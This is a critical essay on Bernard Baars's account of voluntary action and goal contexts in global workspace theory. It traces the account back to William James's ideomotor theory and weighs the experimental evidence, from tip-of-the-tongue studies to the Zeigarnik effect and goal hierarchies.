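# Goal contexts, goal hierarchies and the ideomotor theory of voluntary action in Baars's global workspace theory

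## William James on ideas that produce movements

The psychologist Bernard Baars holds that a voluntary act begins with a brief conscious image of its goal, which unconscious systems carry out unless a competing idea or intention blocks it. This account is part of the global workspace theory of consciousness, which he set out in a book in 1988. He took its core from William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), published nearly a century earlier. James rests most of his long chapter on the will on the example of getting out of bed on a freezing morning in a room with no fire. A man lies there for an hour, telling himself that he will be late and that this is shameful, but he stays because the bed is warm and the air is cold. James says that, in his own experience, he more often than not gets up without making a decision. He starts thinking about the day ahead and briefly forgets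 both the warmth and the cold. Then the thought crosses his mind that he must not lie there any longer, and he finds that he is already up.

James infers that the idea of getting up could produce the movement by itself. The idea had been in the man's mind for an hour, but his acute awareness of the warmth and the cold kept it "in the condition of wish and not of will". Once he stopped thinking about them, the same idea made him get up. James thought this one case held the data for a whole psychology of volition, and he reports that thinking about it first convinced him of the theory. One example is limited support for so broad a claim, though he spends much of the chapter on other evidence, some of it clinical.

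James uses the term "ideo-motor action" for a movement that immediately follows the thought of it. His everyday examples include brushing dust off his sleeve when he notices it mid-conversation, and continuing to eat nuts and raisins after dinner while hardly aware of doing so.

### The argument in steps

The theory comes down to four claims.

1. A person first makes a movement without intending it, by reflex, instinct or chance.
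2. The movement leaves memories of how it felt and what it did.
3. Later, the idea of those effects brings the movement about.
4. Such an idea fails to produce its movement only when other ideas oppose it.

James's claim that voluntary movements first occur unintentionally follows from his definition of a voluntary act as one the agent foresees. Nobody can foresee a movement he has never made. James describes a small child on a station platform who turned pale, burst out crying and ran to hide his face when an express train thundered past. The child was probably almost as astonished by his own behaviour as by the train. A person can want to repeat such a movement, and set out to make it, only after the involuntary outbursts have left memories.

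Some of these memories are of feelings in the muscles, joints and skin of the moving part, which James calls "resident" effects. Others are of effects further off, such as the sound of a sung note or the look of a written word, which he calls "remote". Either sort of memory can cue the movement, but with practice people come to rely on the remote ones, so a trained singer thinks of the note instead of the throat. James cites a small experiment in which a Dr. Southard tried to touch a spot with a pencil while his eyes were closed. Southard missed by an average of 17.13 mm when he had located the spot by touch, and by 12.37 mm when he had located it by sight.

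Wundt, Helmholtz and other leading psychologists of the time held that the mind must also feel the outgoing nervous command, since otherwise it could not tell which muscles to use. James spends about twenty-five pages denying this. His most striking evidence comes from a patient who could move his arms but had lost all feeling in them. The French researchers Gley and Marillier handed him three bottles, two weighing 250 grams and one, full of mercury, weighing 1,850 grams, and he judged all three alike. Lifting the heavy bottle takes a stronger command, so if he could feel the command, he should have noticed the difference. If James is right, only remembered sensations of a movement's effects can specify it in advance.

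James offers a hypothesis about how the effect of a movement can become its cause, using a simplified nervous system with three cells. A stimulus excites a sensory cell, S, which discharges along an inborn path into a motor cell, M, and a muscle contracts. The contraction excites a second sensory cell, K, which registers how the movement felt, looked or sounded. James supposes that currents run from sensory cells towards motor cells and never directly back, and that a discharging cell drains the cells behind it, opening paths from them. K therefore drains into M, and the path between them deepens with use. From then on, anything that excites K, even a memory, tends to set off M. Another new path runs from S to K, so the stimulus now suggests the movement before it happens.

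The same wiring also produces the ideas that oppose a movement. For example, a child reaches for a candle flame and burns himself. The next time he sees the flame, he remembers the burn before his reach is fully under way, and that memory makes him pull his hand back.

Herbort and Butz (2012), in *Too Good to be True?*, explored how far this kind of learning can go by simulating a simple network that strengthens the link between an action and an effect whenever the two occur together. Given a desired effect, the network picks the action most strongly linked to it. It learned what to do with anything from 2 to 250 actions, each with its own effect, though more slowly as the number grew. Irrelevant movements, such as a child's foot-tapping while he learns to throw a ball, could slow learning by up to a factor of ten. The network also did badly when effects came late or a goal took a long sequence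 of actions. James held that in a familiar sequence, such as reciting the alphabet, a person wills only the first movement, and the sensation from each movement triggers the next. But this explanation presupposes that the person has already learned the sequence. Herbort and Butz think that goals requiring several steps need other processes in addition to the direct link from effect to action.

The claim about opposing ideas is the easiest of the four to doubt, because people think of many acts and perform few of them. James replies that "in every such case, without exception" other ideas present at the same time block the movement. He adds that even a blocked idea produces the beginnings of its movement. Spectators at a billiard table make small arm movements along with the player, and the parlour "mind-readers" of his day detected tiny muscular movements in people who were trying not to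 move. He also asks the reader to imagine crooking a finger while holding it straight. The finger tingles but does not visibly move, because the reader is also thinking of keeping it still.

### When an act needs consent or effort

James thinks most simple acts happen without a fiat (Latin for "let it be done"), the mental consent that the act shall happen, though he grants that to most people, himself included, this consent seems the essence of a voluntary act. A man who thinks "I must go downstairs" consents once at most, at the outset, and has turned the door handle before he knows it. An express fiat comes in when an opposing idea must first be neutralised. According to James, the person then feels the blockage give way, like the release of a spring. Likewise, the mere presence of a contrary idea is usually enough to prevent a movement, without a command to stop.

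Deliberation is a longer version of this conflict, sometimes lasting months. James distinguishes five ways in which it ends. The reasons may settle the matter by themselves. A tired person may drift into one option through some outside accident, or plunge into it on an impulse from within. Grief or fear may suddenly change what seems important. Only the fifth type involves a felt effort, which tips the balance while the person keeps both options in full view. James thinks this type is rare. He suggests that people overestimate how often it happens because they notice, while deliberating, how hard it would be to decide right then, and later misremember having made that effort when the decision actually came easily.

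Effort is necessary when a weaker, more "ideal" motive has to beat a stronger habitual or instinctive one. James puts it in symbols, with I for the ideal impulse, P for the opposing propensity and E for the effort:

I < P, but I + E > P.

The effort E acts on attention, not directly on the muscles. A drunkard struggles to keep the thought "this is being a drunkard" in mind, though he is physically able to leave the glass alone. Other descriptions of the situation displace that thought: the brand is new and he ought to try it, the drink is already poured, it is Christmas. If he can hold on to the unwelcome description, its motor effects follow without further effort. An exhausted sailor at the pumps of a sinking ship likewise has to keep his mind on the sea rather than on sleep. James therefore concluded that effort of attention is "the essential phenomenon of will". For him, the whole question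 of free will was whether the amount of E is fixed in advance. He believed in freedom on ethical grounds and thought psychology could never settle the matter.

James is not entirely consistent about the fiat. In one passage, he says that holding a difficult idea in attention is the fiat. A few pages later, he partly qualifies this. A person can attend fully to an act, be about to do it, and then hesitate because he sees that he won't be able to undo it. He then needs a further act of consent, which James admits he cannot analyse. This leaves both attention and consent as candidates for what releases a contested act, and an account that keeps only attention leaves out something James believed he had observed.

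### Where the theory came from

James openly acknowledged his debt to the German philosopher Johann Friedrich Herbart. In the 1820s, Herbart had described mental life as a contest in which ideas inhibit and support one another, and had traced voluntary movement to a learned link between a movement and the sensation it produces. James kept the inhibition but disliked treating ideas as separate agents in conflict. He says that, strictly speaking, a deliberating mind has one complex object before it, and that if anything in the contest is an agent, it is the brain process or the thought as a whole.

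James took from Hermann Lotze, a philosopher trained in medicine, the observation that a pianist or a writer makes very complicated movements from ideas that last barely a second, with no separate act of will for each. He also took the example of the billiard spectators from Lotze. In 1861 the physiologist Emil Harless had published a paper that James said anticipated much of his own argument. It also gave him the word *Effectsbild* for the remembered image of a movement's effect.

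James credits the name "ideo-motor" to the English physiologist William Carpenter. Shin, Choe and Kwon (2023), in *Strong evidence for ideomotor theory*, describe how Carpenter explained swinging pendulums and dowsing rods without appealing to spirits, by proposing that a dominant idea governs the muscles while the will is suspended. James instead called ideo-motor action "the normal process stripped of disguise", and treated deliberate, effortful willing as the complicated case, to be explained afterwards.

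### Thorndike's objection, and the revival of 1970

By 1906 the theory was in the textbooks. In *Elementary Features of Volition*, a chapter for students, Angell thought it safe to assume that every voluntary act involves ideas that anticipate it. He described volition, considered as a strictly mental affair, as only a matter of attention.

Edward Thorndike, best known for his experiments on animal learning, attacked the ideomotor theory in 1913. He objected that we often think of acts without doing them. Shin and colleagues report that he also dismissed as magical superstition the notion that an idea can produce the act it represents or resembles. There is no general reason why a likeness of something should cause it.

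James answered the obvious objection, that people often think of an action without doing it, with the example of a man in bed who thinks for an hour about getting up but stays there because he is also thinking of the cold. In a footnote he added that the motor system has some inertia, which an idea must reach a certain intensity to overcome. His 1892 abridgement, *Psychology / Briefer Course*, includes this condition in the main text, where the idea must be "sufficiently intense". But if a faint idea can fail to produce movement when no other idea opposes it, then opposing ideas cannot account for every failure "without exception". With both answers available, a defender can explain away any failure unless he has an independent way to detect the opposing idea or measure the strength of the first one. The faint movements would help here, since a blocked idea ought to leave some trace in the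 muscles.

The charge of magic is less damaging. In James's scheme, the idea of a movement produces the movement because experience has formed a path from K to M. The idea resembles the movement because it is a memory of what that movement once did, but the resemblance does not cause the movement. Thorndike accepted learned connections in general, and his own psychology consisted of them. Angell's sympathetic account of how an infant learns to grasp a rattle raises a harder question for James. The baby flails about, happens to catch hold of the rattle, and enjoys the result, and the enjoyment helps to fix the successful movement as a habit. In this account the pleasant outcome explains much of the learning, and one may wonder how much the image contributes.

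The ideomotor theory lapsed mainly because psychologists changed their minds about what could count as an explanation, not because a decisive experiment refuted it. John Watson published his behaviourist programme in 1913, and for decades afterwards many American experimenters would not treat a mental image as the cause of anything. Ideas are also hard to study experimentally, because an experimenter can neither observe a subject's idea nor easily control it. Shin and colleagues suspect that this difficulty still leads researchers to study stimuli and effects instead of the idea itself.

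The American psychologist Anthony Greenwald revived the theory in 1970, in an article in *Psychological Review* on sensory feedback and the control of performance. He restated James's idea of a movement's effects as an image of the feedback from a response. A person learns this image through repetition, and it then comes before the response and selects it. On this version of the theory, people should respond faster when the signal resembles the feedback from their own response, so they should be quicker to say a letter they hear than to write it. Experimenters could now test the theory by measuring reaction times, without asking anyone to introspect.

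Herbort and Butz summarise the "strong" version of ideomotor theory that later researchers study in three assumptions: a person anticipates an action's effects, the anticipation directly activates the action, and the links between actions and effects form more or less regardless of what the person intends at the time. None of these assumptions includes the fiat or the effort of attention, which take up much of James's chapter.

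### What Baars could not take over

Baars returned to James in the 1980s for his account of the conscious idea and its competitors, but he could not use the theory as it stood because James resisted the notion of unconscious mental processes. Elsewhere in the *Principles*, James examines and rejects the supposed proofs of unconscious mental states, so in the chapter on will he treats whatever lies beyond the conscious idea as physiology. For him, the psychology of volition ends when one idea prevails, and the movement is left to "executive ganglia" outside the mind. On this view, a man who wills to sneeze has willed just as truly as a man who wills to write, even though no sneeze comes.

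Baars needed to make only a fairly small change to James's account of how a goal is carried out. He replaced James's ganglia with specialized processors, unconscious systems that each do one kind of work, and he counts what they do as part of psychology. His account of how a goal is blocked required a bigger break. In James's account, a reason against acting stops the act by its "bare presence to the mind", which is why the man gets up once he forgets the cold. Baars needs a goal to be able to block an act that conflicts with it even when the person isn't thinking about that goal.

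James comes near the idea of an unconscious goal in places. During indecision, he says, the background of reasons, "however dimly felt", holds action back. He also says that before a person utters the letter A, the general intention to recite the alphabet is already present, and nervous tension is rising along the whole chain of letters to come. Some patients with a numb hand can write correctly with their eyes shut, and James accepts that a split-off part of consciousness is guiding the hand. He always attributes control either to consciousness, however faint or divided, or to the nerves. Baars attributes it to an unconscious goal that represents a future state and constrains what comes to mind, which he calls a goal context.

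## Intentions as unconscious goal contexts

Baars introduces the goal context with James's example, from the *Principles*, of trying to recall a forgotten name. The gap where the name should be is "intensely active". It seems to draw the person in a certain direction, and if somebody suggests a wrong name, he rejects it at once, although he can't produce the right one. Psychologists now call this the tip-of-the-tongue state. James noticed something similar in the moment before speaking, when a person knows what he means to say but has hardly any words or images in mind. As the words arrive, he accepts those that fit and rejects the others.

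Baars draws five claims about the tip-of-the-tongue state from these passages.

1. It represents the missing word in some detail, since the person can tell a right candidate from a wrong one.
2. It occupies limited capacity, the small amount that anyone can attend to at one time. Nobody can hunt for a word and contemplate a picture together.
3. It starts a search, so candidate words keep coming to mind.
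4. It ends only when the right word turns up.
5. It has no sensory qualities, such as colour, pitch, warmth or location.

The first four claims make the state look like a conscious event, but the fifth sets it apart from images, feelings and inner speech, which all have such qualities. Baars resolves this with his global workspace theory, in which a "workspace" of limited capacity holds the conscious content of the moment and broadcasts it to many unconscious processors. Contexts are unconscious knowledge structures that shape what enters the workspace without entering it themselves. For example, they lead a reader to take "case" to mean a briefcase in one sentence and a sad case in another. Baars treats the tip-of-the-tongue state as a goal context whose goal is to recall the word. This context dominates the workspace until a suitable word appears.

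Baars then extends this to action with the example of a runner who has heard "get set" and is waiting for a delayed "go". The runner's intention to run is at its strongest and any distraction would disturb it, yet the runner may have no image of running. Baars concludes that what common sense calls an intention is a goal context, and uses the two terms interchangeably.

The fourth claim is too strong. People find the word during the experience only about half the time, and Baars himself acknowledges that they may give up the search when a larger goal makes it no longer worthwhile.

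### What people know about a word they can't recall

Brown and McNeill reported the first experiment on the tip-of-the-tongue state in *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon* (1966). They read definitions of 49 rare words, such as "sampan" and "nepotism", to 56 Harvard and Radcliffe students. Students raised their hands if they felt sure that they knew the word and were about to recall it. They then guessed its first letter and number of syllables, and wrote down any similar words that came to mind.

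The students reported 360 such states. In 233 of them, the student either recognised the word when the experimenters read it out or eventually recalled a different word he had been looking for. In these cases, students' guesses at the first letter were right 57% of the time. Students looking for "sampan" came up with Saipan, Siam and sarong, which sound like it, and with barge, houseboat and junk, which resemble it in meaning. Across all the targets, 49% of the similar-sounding words began with the right letter, compared with 8% of the words similar in meaning.

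These results seem to support the claim that the state represents the missing word. But Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, point out that Brown and McNeill collected no guesses from students who had failed to recall a word and were not in the state. Koriat and Lieblich added this comparison in 1974 and found that people in the state produced more partial information. In 2023, Huebert and colleagues instead measured the share of offered guesses that were correct. They found that people in the state offered more guesses, but each guess was no more likely to be right.

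This finding doesn't undermine Baars's argument, because he relies mainly on people's ability to tell right words from wrong ones, for which the evidence is better. Cleary and Schwartz report that the tip-of-the-tongue state strongly predicts success when people try to pick the right word from among several. This shows that the word is in memory, but not that the state itself contains a representation of it. They regard the state as a feeling that recall is near, which comes from the mind's monitoring of its own memory and is distinct from retrieval. On their view, people could be matching candidate words against the stored word while the feeling arises from something else.

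Baars combines the search, the standard for judging candidates and the feeling of closeness into one state, but they can occur separately. A person can try hard to recall a word without feeling that it is near, and still intend to recall it just as much as someone who has the feeling. The tip-of-the-tongue state may therefore be an unusually vivid case of intending, and some of its features may not belong to intentions in general.

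### An intention as an expectation about oneself

Baars thinks intentions and expectations are basically the same thing. Both represent the future. Events in the outside world fulfil expectations, while a person's own actions fulfil intentions, so an intention is an expectation about oneself.

Baars uses surprise to detect intentions that people can't report. Surprise is a sign of a violated expectation, so people who are surprised by their own act must have expected to do something else. For example, people who make a slip of the tongue are often startled by it and correct it immediately. If they deliberately repeat the slip a moment later to show a friend what they said, they make the same sounds but aren't surprised.

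Baars, Michael Motley and Carl Camden looked for a bodily sign of this surprise. They induced slips in the laboratory and recorded the galvanic skin response, a change in the skin's electrical conductance that accompanies arousal. The response was large after sexually explicit slips, much smaller after neutral slips, and absent when the speaker spoke correctly. Baars interprets the larger response as greater surprise, but sexual slips are also more embarrassing, and embarrassment raises skin conductance too. The difference between neutral slips and correct speech is therefore better evidence of surprise.

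Penfield and Roberts described a related case from brain surgery on conscious patients. When the surgeon stimulated one woman's motor cortex, her hand moved. Asked whether she was moving it, she said the doctor was. Baars doesn't claim to know how she could tell, but her answer makes sense if people compare their movements with what they expected to do.

The equation of intention with expectation has counterexamples in both directions. An insomniac may fully expect to lie awake without intending to. The philosopher Donald Davidson described a man who presses hard as he writes, intending to make ten legible carbon copies but not confident that he is succeeding. Baars's definition of a goal context handles these cases better, because a goal context also constrains the processes that can help to reach the goal. This guiding role, more than the expectation, makes something an intention. The writer's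 intention makes him press harder, whereas the insomniac's expectation doesn't direct any process towards keeping him awake.

### A conscious problem, unconscious work and a conscious answer

Goal contexts begin and end with conscious events. A person consciously takes in a question, unconscious processes work on it under the guidance of a goal context, and the answer comes to consciousness. Baars calls this the conscious-unconscious-conscious triad. A hard problem takes several triads in a row, with the answer from one setting up the question for the next. He gives the example of multiplying 12 by 24 in one's head.

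| Step | What happens | Conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person takes on the problem: multiply 12 × 24 | Yes |
| 2 | Search for subgoals | No |
| 3 | "First multiply the units by 24" | Yes |
| 4 | "Multiply 2 × 24" | Yes |
| 5 | Search for the answer | No |
| 6 | "48" | Yes |
| 7 | "Now multiply 10 × 24" | Yes |
| 8 | Add a zero to 24 | No |
| 9 | "48, 240" | Yes |
| 10 | "Now add the two" | Yes |
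| 11 | Add 48 and 240 | No |
| 12 | "288" | Yes |

Baars offers the sequence as an illustration, not as a record of anyone's thinking. He suggests that a person very skilled at calculation might be conscious of only two of these steps, while a novice might need more conscious steps than the table contains.

In the model, the workspace broadcasts the conscious problem both to potential goal contexts and to processors that might be able to solve it. The goal contexts compete, and the winner begins to restrict what else can become conscious, which keeps the person's mind on the problem. If some processor can solve the problem by routine, as with 2 × 24 for most adults, the answer comes to mind. If the processors get stuck, the obstacle itself may become conscious, and the workspace then broadcasts it and recruits further help. Another goal may also displace the problem, so that the person loses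 track of it. All of this can happen without the person knowing that he is solving a problem.

Simple actions follow the same pattern. Someone who decides to wiggle a finger is conscious of what he wants to do and then of the finger moving, but he knows nothing about the stage in between. Most people don't realise that the muscles that move the finger are in the forearm.

Baars also finds the triad in daydreams, in the mathematician Henri Poincaré's account of his discoveries, and in the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Including such varied cases weakens the argument. The cube flips without the viewer needing a goal, so an unconscious interval between two conscious events is not by itself evidence of an intention. Introspective reports are another problem, because a step that seems unconscious may have been briefly conscious and then forgotten.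 Baars concedes that this could have happened to Poincaré.

Baars and McGovern (1996), in *Cognitive views of consciousness*, describe an experiment that gives firmer support for the unconscious stage. Bowers and colleagues showed people two sets of three words and asked in which set all three words went with a fourth. "Playing", "credit" and "report" all go with "card", but no word goes with all of "still", "pages" and "music". People could pick the solvable set even when they couldn't find the missing word. Unconscious processing had evidently got close enough to an answer to guide a deliberate choice before the answer came to mind.

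### What happens to an unfinished goal

If a conscious problem sets up a goal context, the context should keep influencing the person's thoughts until the problem is solved. Baars's favourite evidence for this is a 1981 experiment by Klos and Singer on college students who had persistent conflicts with their parents. Klos and Singer presented the students with a dramatised conflict, such as an argument over borrowing the parents' car keys. The students then lay down in a quiet room and reported whatever came to mind. They had significantly more thoughts about the argument when the drama had left it unresolved than when it had resolved it. Baars doesn't say how large the difference was. Emotion may explain some of the effect, since an unresolved quarrel is probably more upsetting than a resolved one and people dwell on what upsets them.

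Baars also cites the Zeigarnik effect, which has a much longer and more troubled history. In the 1920s, the psychologist Kurt Lewin proposed that forming an intention creates a tension that lasts until the person carries out the intention. Bluma Zeigarnik tested this by giving 32 children and adults about twenty small tasks each and interrupting some of them. Afterwards they recalled about 1.6 interrupted tasks for every completed one. Her own method of averaging gave a ratio of 1.9, but a few extreme scores can inflate that figure. Maria Ovsiankina used a similar procedure to test whether people would return to an interrupted task when they had the chance, and 91% of her participants did.

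Ghibellini and Meier's *Interruption, recall and resumption* (2025) pooled the results of 59 publications on the two effects. Zeigarnik's result did not hold on average across 38 publications, in which people recalled 0.99 interrupted tasks for every completed one. The standardised effect size was small (0.15), and only eight publications gave enough detail to calculate it. Ovsiankina's result was better supported. People resumed interrupted tasks about 67% of the time, though the figure ranged from 36% to 100% between studies.

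Baars knew in 1988 that the Zeigarnik effect was in dispute. He argued that people soon drop laboratory tasks that don't matter to them, so the effect should depend on personal relevance. The meta-analysis gives this defence mixed support. The ratio was 1.07 in relaxed conditions but 0.88 in experiments that presented the tasks as a measure of ability or put people under pressure to perform, which should have made the tasks matter more. But a 1963 study found a stronger effect in volunteers, who presumably cared more about the tasks, than in students who had to take part. Ghibellini and Meier suggest that a demanding situation excites some people and threatens others, and that those who feel threatened may prefer to remember their successes. If so, personal relevance alone can't predict the result.

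The loss of the memory effect weakens Baars's account less than it might seem to, because he describes the Zeigarnik phenomenon as a tendency to complete what is incomplete, which is closer to what Ovsiankina measured. A goal context is supposed to steer what a person thinks and does next, and it doesn't have to improve memory for a list of tasks to do that.

Malerstein's 1969 resumption study comes especially close to Baars's idea. Malerstein interrupted people working on a puzzle, gave them another task, and then left them alone. Some had Korsakoff's syndrome, which causes severe amnesia. A number of these patients went back to the puzzle, including some who didn't remember it. An intention that outlasts the conscious memory of forming it would support Baars's idea. But the patients had twenty minutes to fill and may have gone back to the puzzle out of boredom, and Malerstein acknowledged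 that his manner or passing remarks might have influenced them.

Boredom also complicates the 67% figure. Ghibellini and Meier compare it with a chance rate of 50%, but it isn't clear what chance would mean for somebody sitting in a room with a half-finished puzzle. The best answer to this worry is a 1933 study by Mahler, in which people who were offered interesting alternatives still returned to the interrupted task.

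Some researchers now use Zeigarnik's name for the return of unfinished business to people's thoughts, which Klos and Singer measured. For instance, Wendsche, Weigelt and Syrek (2026) use it this way in *Unfinished work tasks and work-related thoughts during off-job time*, a meta-analysis on thinking about work after going home.

### Is the intention really unconscious?

A person with a word on the tip of his tongue notices the state, can raise his hand to report it, and finds that it crowds out other thoughts. Most people would call such a state conscious, as Cleary and Schwartz do in their definition. James did too, calling the intention to say something "an absolutely distinct state of consciousness" in a passage that Baars quotes.

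Baars's quotation from James leaves out a sentence that Brown and McNeill include: "the gap of one word does not feel like the gap of another". Baars says that two such states don't sound different even though the words do. That may be true, but James thought they felt different.

Baars's inference that intentions are unconscious because they have no sensory qualities depends on the assumption that everything conscious has sensory qualities. Psychologists fought over this assumption in the first decade of the twentieth century. Oswald Külpe and his colleagues at Würzburg gave people short problems and asked them to describe what had gone through their minds. Their subjects often reported a thought or a readiness to respond with no image attached. Edward Titchener, at Cornell, replied that properly trained observers could always find a faint image or bodily sensation if they looked carefully.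 Each side could blame the other's introspection, and neither had another method for settling the question.

The Würzburg group also developed a precursor of the goal context. Narziss Ach noticed that people shown the same pair of digits think of the sum or the difference depending on the task they accepted beforehand, even if they aren't thinking about the instruction when the digits appear. Ach called this influence a "determining tendency".

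Baars agrees with the Würzburg group that an intention is not an image. He is also drawn to the older idea that people become conscious of even abstract thoughts through fleeting images or words, which fits Titchener's view. On his account, whatever remains without the images or words is unconscious context. This reconciles the two views, but it assumes that conscious thought requires images or words, which was the point in dispute.

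Philosophers have since reopened the question under the name of cognitive phenomenology, asking whether thinking has an experiential character beyond the images, feelings and inner speech that accompany it. Galen Strawson imagines a Frenchman and an Englishman who knows no French listening to the same news broadcast in French. Both hear the same sounds, but only the Frenchman understands them, and Strawson argues that this makes his experience different. Sceptics such as Jesse Prinz and Peter Carruthers reply that understanding changes a listener's images, emotions and attention, and that these changes explain the whole difference. If Strawson is right, an intention could be conscious without any sensory qualities, so Baars could not use the lack of such qualities to argue that intentions are unconscious. The debate is unresolved and still relies largely on introspection.

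Baars could explain the feeling of a particular gap as the sceptics would. He accepts that images and inner speech may accompany an intention. Brown and McNeill's students, for example, wrote down 224 words that sounded like the ones they were trying to recall. Someone with "Siam" and "sarong" in mind will feel different from someone looking for another word, even if the goal context behind the search is unconscious. This explanation works less well for the moment James described before speaking, when the speaker has hardly any words or images in mind.

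By 1996 Baars had changed his classification, conceding much of the objection. Baars and McGovern count a mental event as unconscious only if people can't voluntarily report it or act on it, even under the best conditions for reporting. People readily report the tip-of-the-tongue state, so it isn't unconscious by this criterion. It fits well in a third category they add, the "fringe conscious", for experiences that people report accurately and with confidence but can't describe in detail, such as a feeling of familiarity or rightness. Baars and McGovern also list intentions among the things people can be conscious of.

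Baars and McGovern mention Bruce Mangan's proposal that fringe experiences may escape the usual limit on conscious capacity. For example, a melody can feel familiar and moving without either feeling pushing the melody out of mind. But in 1988 Baars argued that the tip-of-the-tongue state does push other contents out. If Mangan is right, the feeling can't be what uses up the capacity, and the most likely cause is the effort of searching for the word. Baars relies on everyday observation rather than measurement, so his evidence can't separate the effect of the feeling from that of the search.

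A more modest version of Baars's view, that the detailed structure of an intention is largely unconscious, is easier to defend. A person speaking a sentence follows the rules of grammar, speaks at a suitable volume and tries not to sound stuffy. He couldn't list these constraints, yet he notices at once if he breaks one. He may well be conscious, though, in the vague way that James described, of being about to say something. Baars's account of action requires only that goals can influence a person while he isn't thinking about them, not that he is unaware of intending anything.

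### When people give the wrong reasons

In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published a review of experiments in which people gave mistaken explanations of their own behaviour. In the best-known one, shoppers examined four pairs of stockings in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned the position of the stockings.

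Baars takes such results as support for his view. If intentions have no qualities that people can inspect, people have to translate them into words or images before reporting them, and may get the translation wrong. Baars contrasts this with people's reports of mental images, or of the steps they take while solving a problem aloud, which can be quite accurate under good conditions.

The stocking experiment is poor evidence about intentions, however. Position caused the shoppers' choices, but none of them intended to choose the pair on the right. Asked what she was trying to do, a shopper would presumably have said she was looking for the best pair, and she would have been correct. The experiment shows that people invent explanations when they can't observe the causes of their behaviour. They would do this even if their intentions were fully conscious, so the result doesn't favour Baars over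 his critics.

A fairer test would need to identify a person's goal without relying on his own report. Baars suggests using ambiguous situations, because a goal context should bias how a person interprets or responds to them. He gives the example of asking someone to repeat "poke" over and over and then say what the white of an egg is called. People tend to answer "the yolk", although they know better. He attributes this to a change in the goal context, but the simpler explanation is that repeating "poke" makes a similar-sounding word easier to say.

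Baars recognizes that it is hard to tell a goal from knowledge that happens to be active at the same time, and he proposes a comparison that might separate them. A hungry person walking to the refrigerator should have food on their mind, and so should a person who isn't hungry but is watching someone else walk there. If goals have an effect of their own, the hungry person should make more slips that express a wish to eat than the observer does.

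## How goals are nested and ranked

A student searching a library shelf wants a book for its information, the information for his thesis, the thesis for his doctorate and the doctorate for a career. Baars calls a set of nested goal contexts like this the Dominant Goal Hierarchy while it constrains the global workspace. It is part of a larger Dominant Context Hierarchy, which also includes conceptual contexts, such as the assumption that the library arranges books by subject, and perceptual contexts, such as the visual system's assumption that light comes from above.

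Lower goals presuppose higher ones. For example, looking along this shelf makes sense only if the student wants the book. Compatible goals constrain the same act together, while goals at the same level that exclude each other, such as finding the book and going to lunch, compete for the workspace. Baars thinks a person can be conscious of only one thing at a time, but many compatible goal contexts can shape that one thing.

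A goal that loses the competition may remain ready to compete again. If someone starts a conversation because he is bored, the boredom may come back when the conversation ends, because that makes room at that level of the goal hierarchy.

Baars thinks of each context as a coalition of specialized processors that has become stable over time, and compares it to a majority party in a legislature. The coalition can break up, and its members can join others.

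### The goals behind one sentence

Baars's main illustration is speech. Suppose a nurse at a patient's bedside sees that a doctor has written down ten times the right dose. She says quietly, "Could you check that dose with me?" The table applies some of Baars's levels to her sentence.

| Level | Her goal | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Loudness and speed | The doctor hears her and the patient doesn't | The patient hears and takes fright |
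| Intonation | It sounds like a request | It sounds like an accusation |
| Syntax | The words form an English question | "Could check you that dose" |
| Meaning | "That dose" picks out the wrong figure | The doctor checks a different drug |
| Conversational norms | She is polite but clear | The doctor takes it as small talk |
| Social aims | She seems competent and respectful | She embarrasses a colleague |
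| Lasting aim | The patient stays safe | The doctor says "later" and gives the drug |

All of these goals constrain the same seven words, though the nurse may be conscious only of an image of the sentence.

Speech errors give good evidence that some levels work separately. In an example from the linguist Victoria Fromkin, a speaker who meant to say "an eating marathon" said "a meeting arathon". The "m" moved to the wrong word, but the article changed from "an" to "a" to match. The rule for articles was still working after the plan for the sounds had gone wrong.

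The evidence for nesting is weaker. The nurse is polite because she wants the doctor to listen, and she wants him to listen because she wants to protect the patient, so these goals form a chain of means and ends. But her syntax and her loudness are separate requirements on the same act, and neither is a means to the other. Baars draws all the levels as stacked frames, which makes speech look more strictly hierarchical than it is.

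### Angry words in innocent sentences

Baars's direct evidence that compatible goals work together comes from an unpublished 1986 study he did with Cohen and Bower. They used posthypnotic suggestion to make some people angry and others happy, then asked them to complete unemotional sentences by choosing the best of four phrases. In one sentence, the speaker always lost to a man at cards and wanted to "beat him", "win", "succeed" or "come off well" more often. In another, a shop worker still had a few customers to "finish off", "help", "attend to" or "handle".

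"Beat him" and "finish off" fit the innocent sentences but also have violent meanings. Baars reports that angry participants chose such phrases far more often than happy participants did, but he gives no percentages or number of participants. He takes the result to mean that the choices satisfied two contexts at once, the anger and the task of completing the sentence.

This is hard to accept because the evidence relies on hypnotic suggestion. People who respond well to hypnosis may also be quick to work out what the hypnotist wants, and someone given a suggestion to feel angry may pick angry phrases to oblige. Baars explains hypnosis as an absorbed state in which ideas meet very little competition. If he is right, hypnosis is an odd way to study how goals share control in ordinary life.

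Even if the anger was real, it may not have acted as a goal. Anger may bring violent words to mind whether or not the person wants to hurt anyone. Experimenters could compare angry people with people who had just watched someone else get angry, as with Baars's hungry person and observer. They could also see what people in a neutral mood choose, since the happy participants may have been avoiding the violent phrases.

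Motley, Camden and Baars found a related effect without hypnosis in 1979. People who had been warned of a possible electric shock made more slips of the tongue related to shocks. The experiment avoids the worry about hypnosis but not the one about word associations, because a person expecting a shock is bound to be thinking about shocks.

### Importance as a place in the hierarchy

In 1988 Baars complained that cognitive psychology had no widely accepted account of why some things matter more to people than others. He proposed that the goal hierarchy could provide one. In this hierarchy, the search for food presupposes the need to eat, which presupposes the need to survive. An event matters because of the goals it affects, and important events usually push less important ones out of consciousness.

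Something trivial can become important when it is consciously connected with a goal that already ranks high. Pavlov's dogs had usually gone without food for about a day, so eating was very important to them, and the bell became important because it signalled food. Advertisers did the same for underarm deodorant by reminding millions of people that their social acceptance depended on it. Baars suggests that people notice their own names so easily because they have connected them since childhood with care, food and punishment.

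Baars calls the order of goals partial, which in mathematics means that it leaves some pairs unranked. A person may want to learn the piano and get fit. Neither goal presupposes the other, so the hierarchy doesn't rank them. The order also changes with circumstances. Food drops in rank after a meal and rises again as a person gets hungry.

Baars uses one hierarchy to represent both which goals depend on which others and how much a person cares about each, and the example of food shows why this is a problem. The search for food presupposes the need to eat both before and after lunch, but eating is less urgent after lunch. The difference is even sharper for a hunger striker, who puts a political aim above eating and perhaps above survival, though he has to stay alive to continue the strike. Since the dependence between goals doesn't determine how much a person cares about each, Baars also needs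 some measure of strength, and he doesn't say how to get one.

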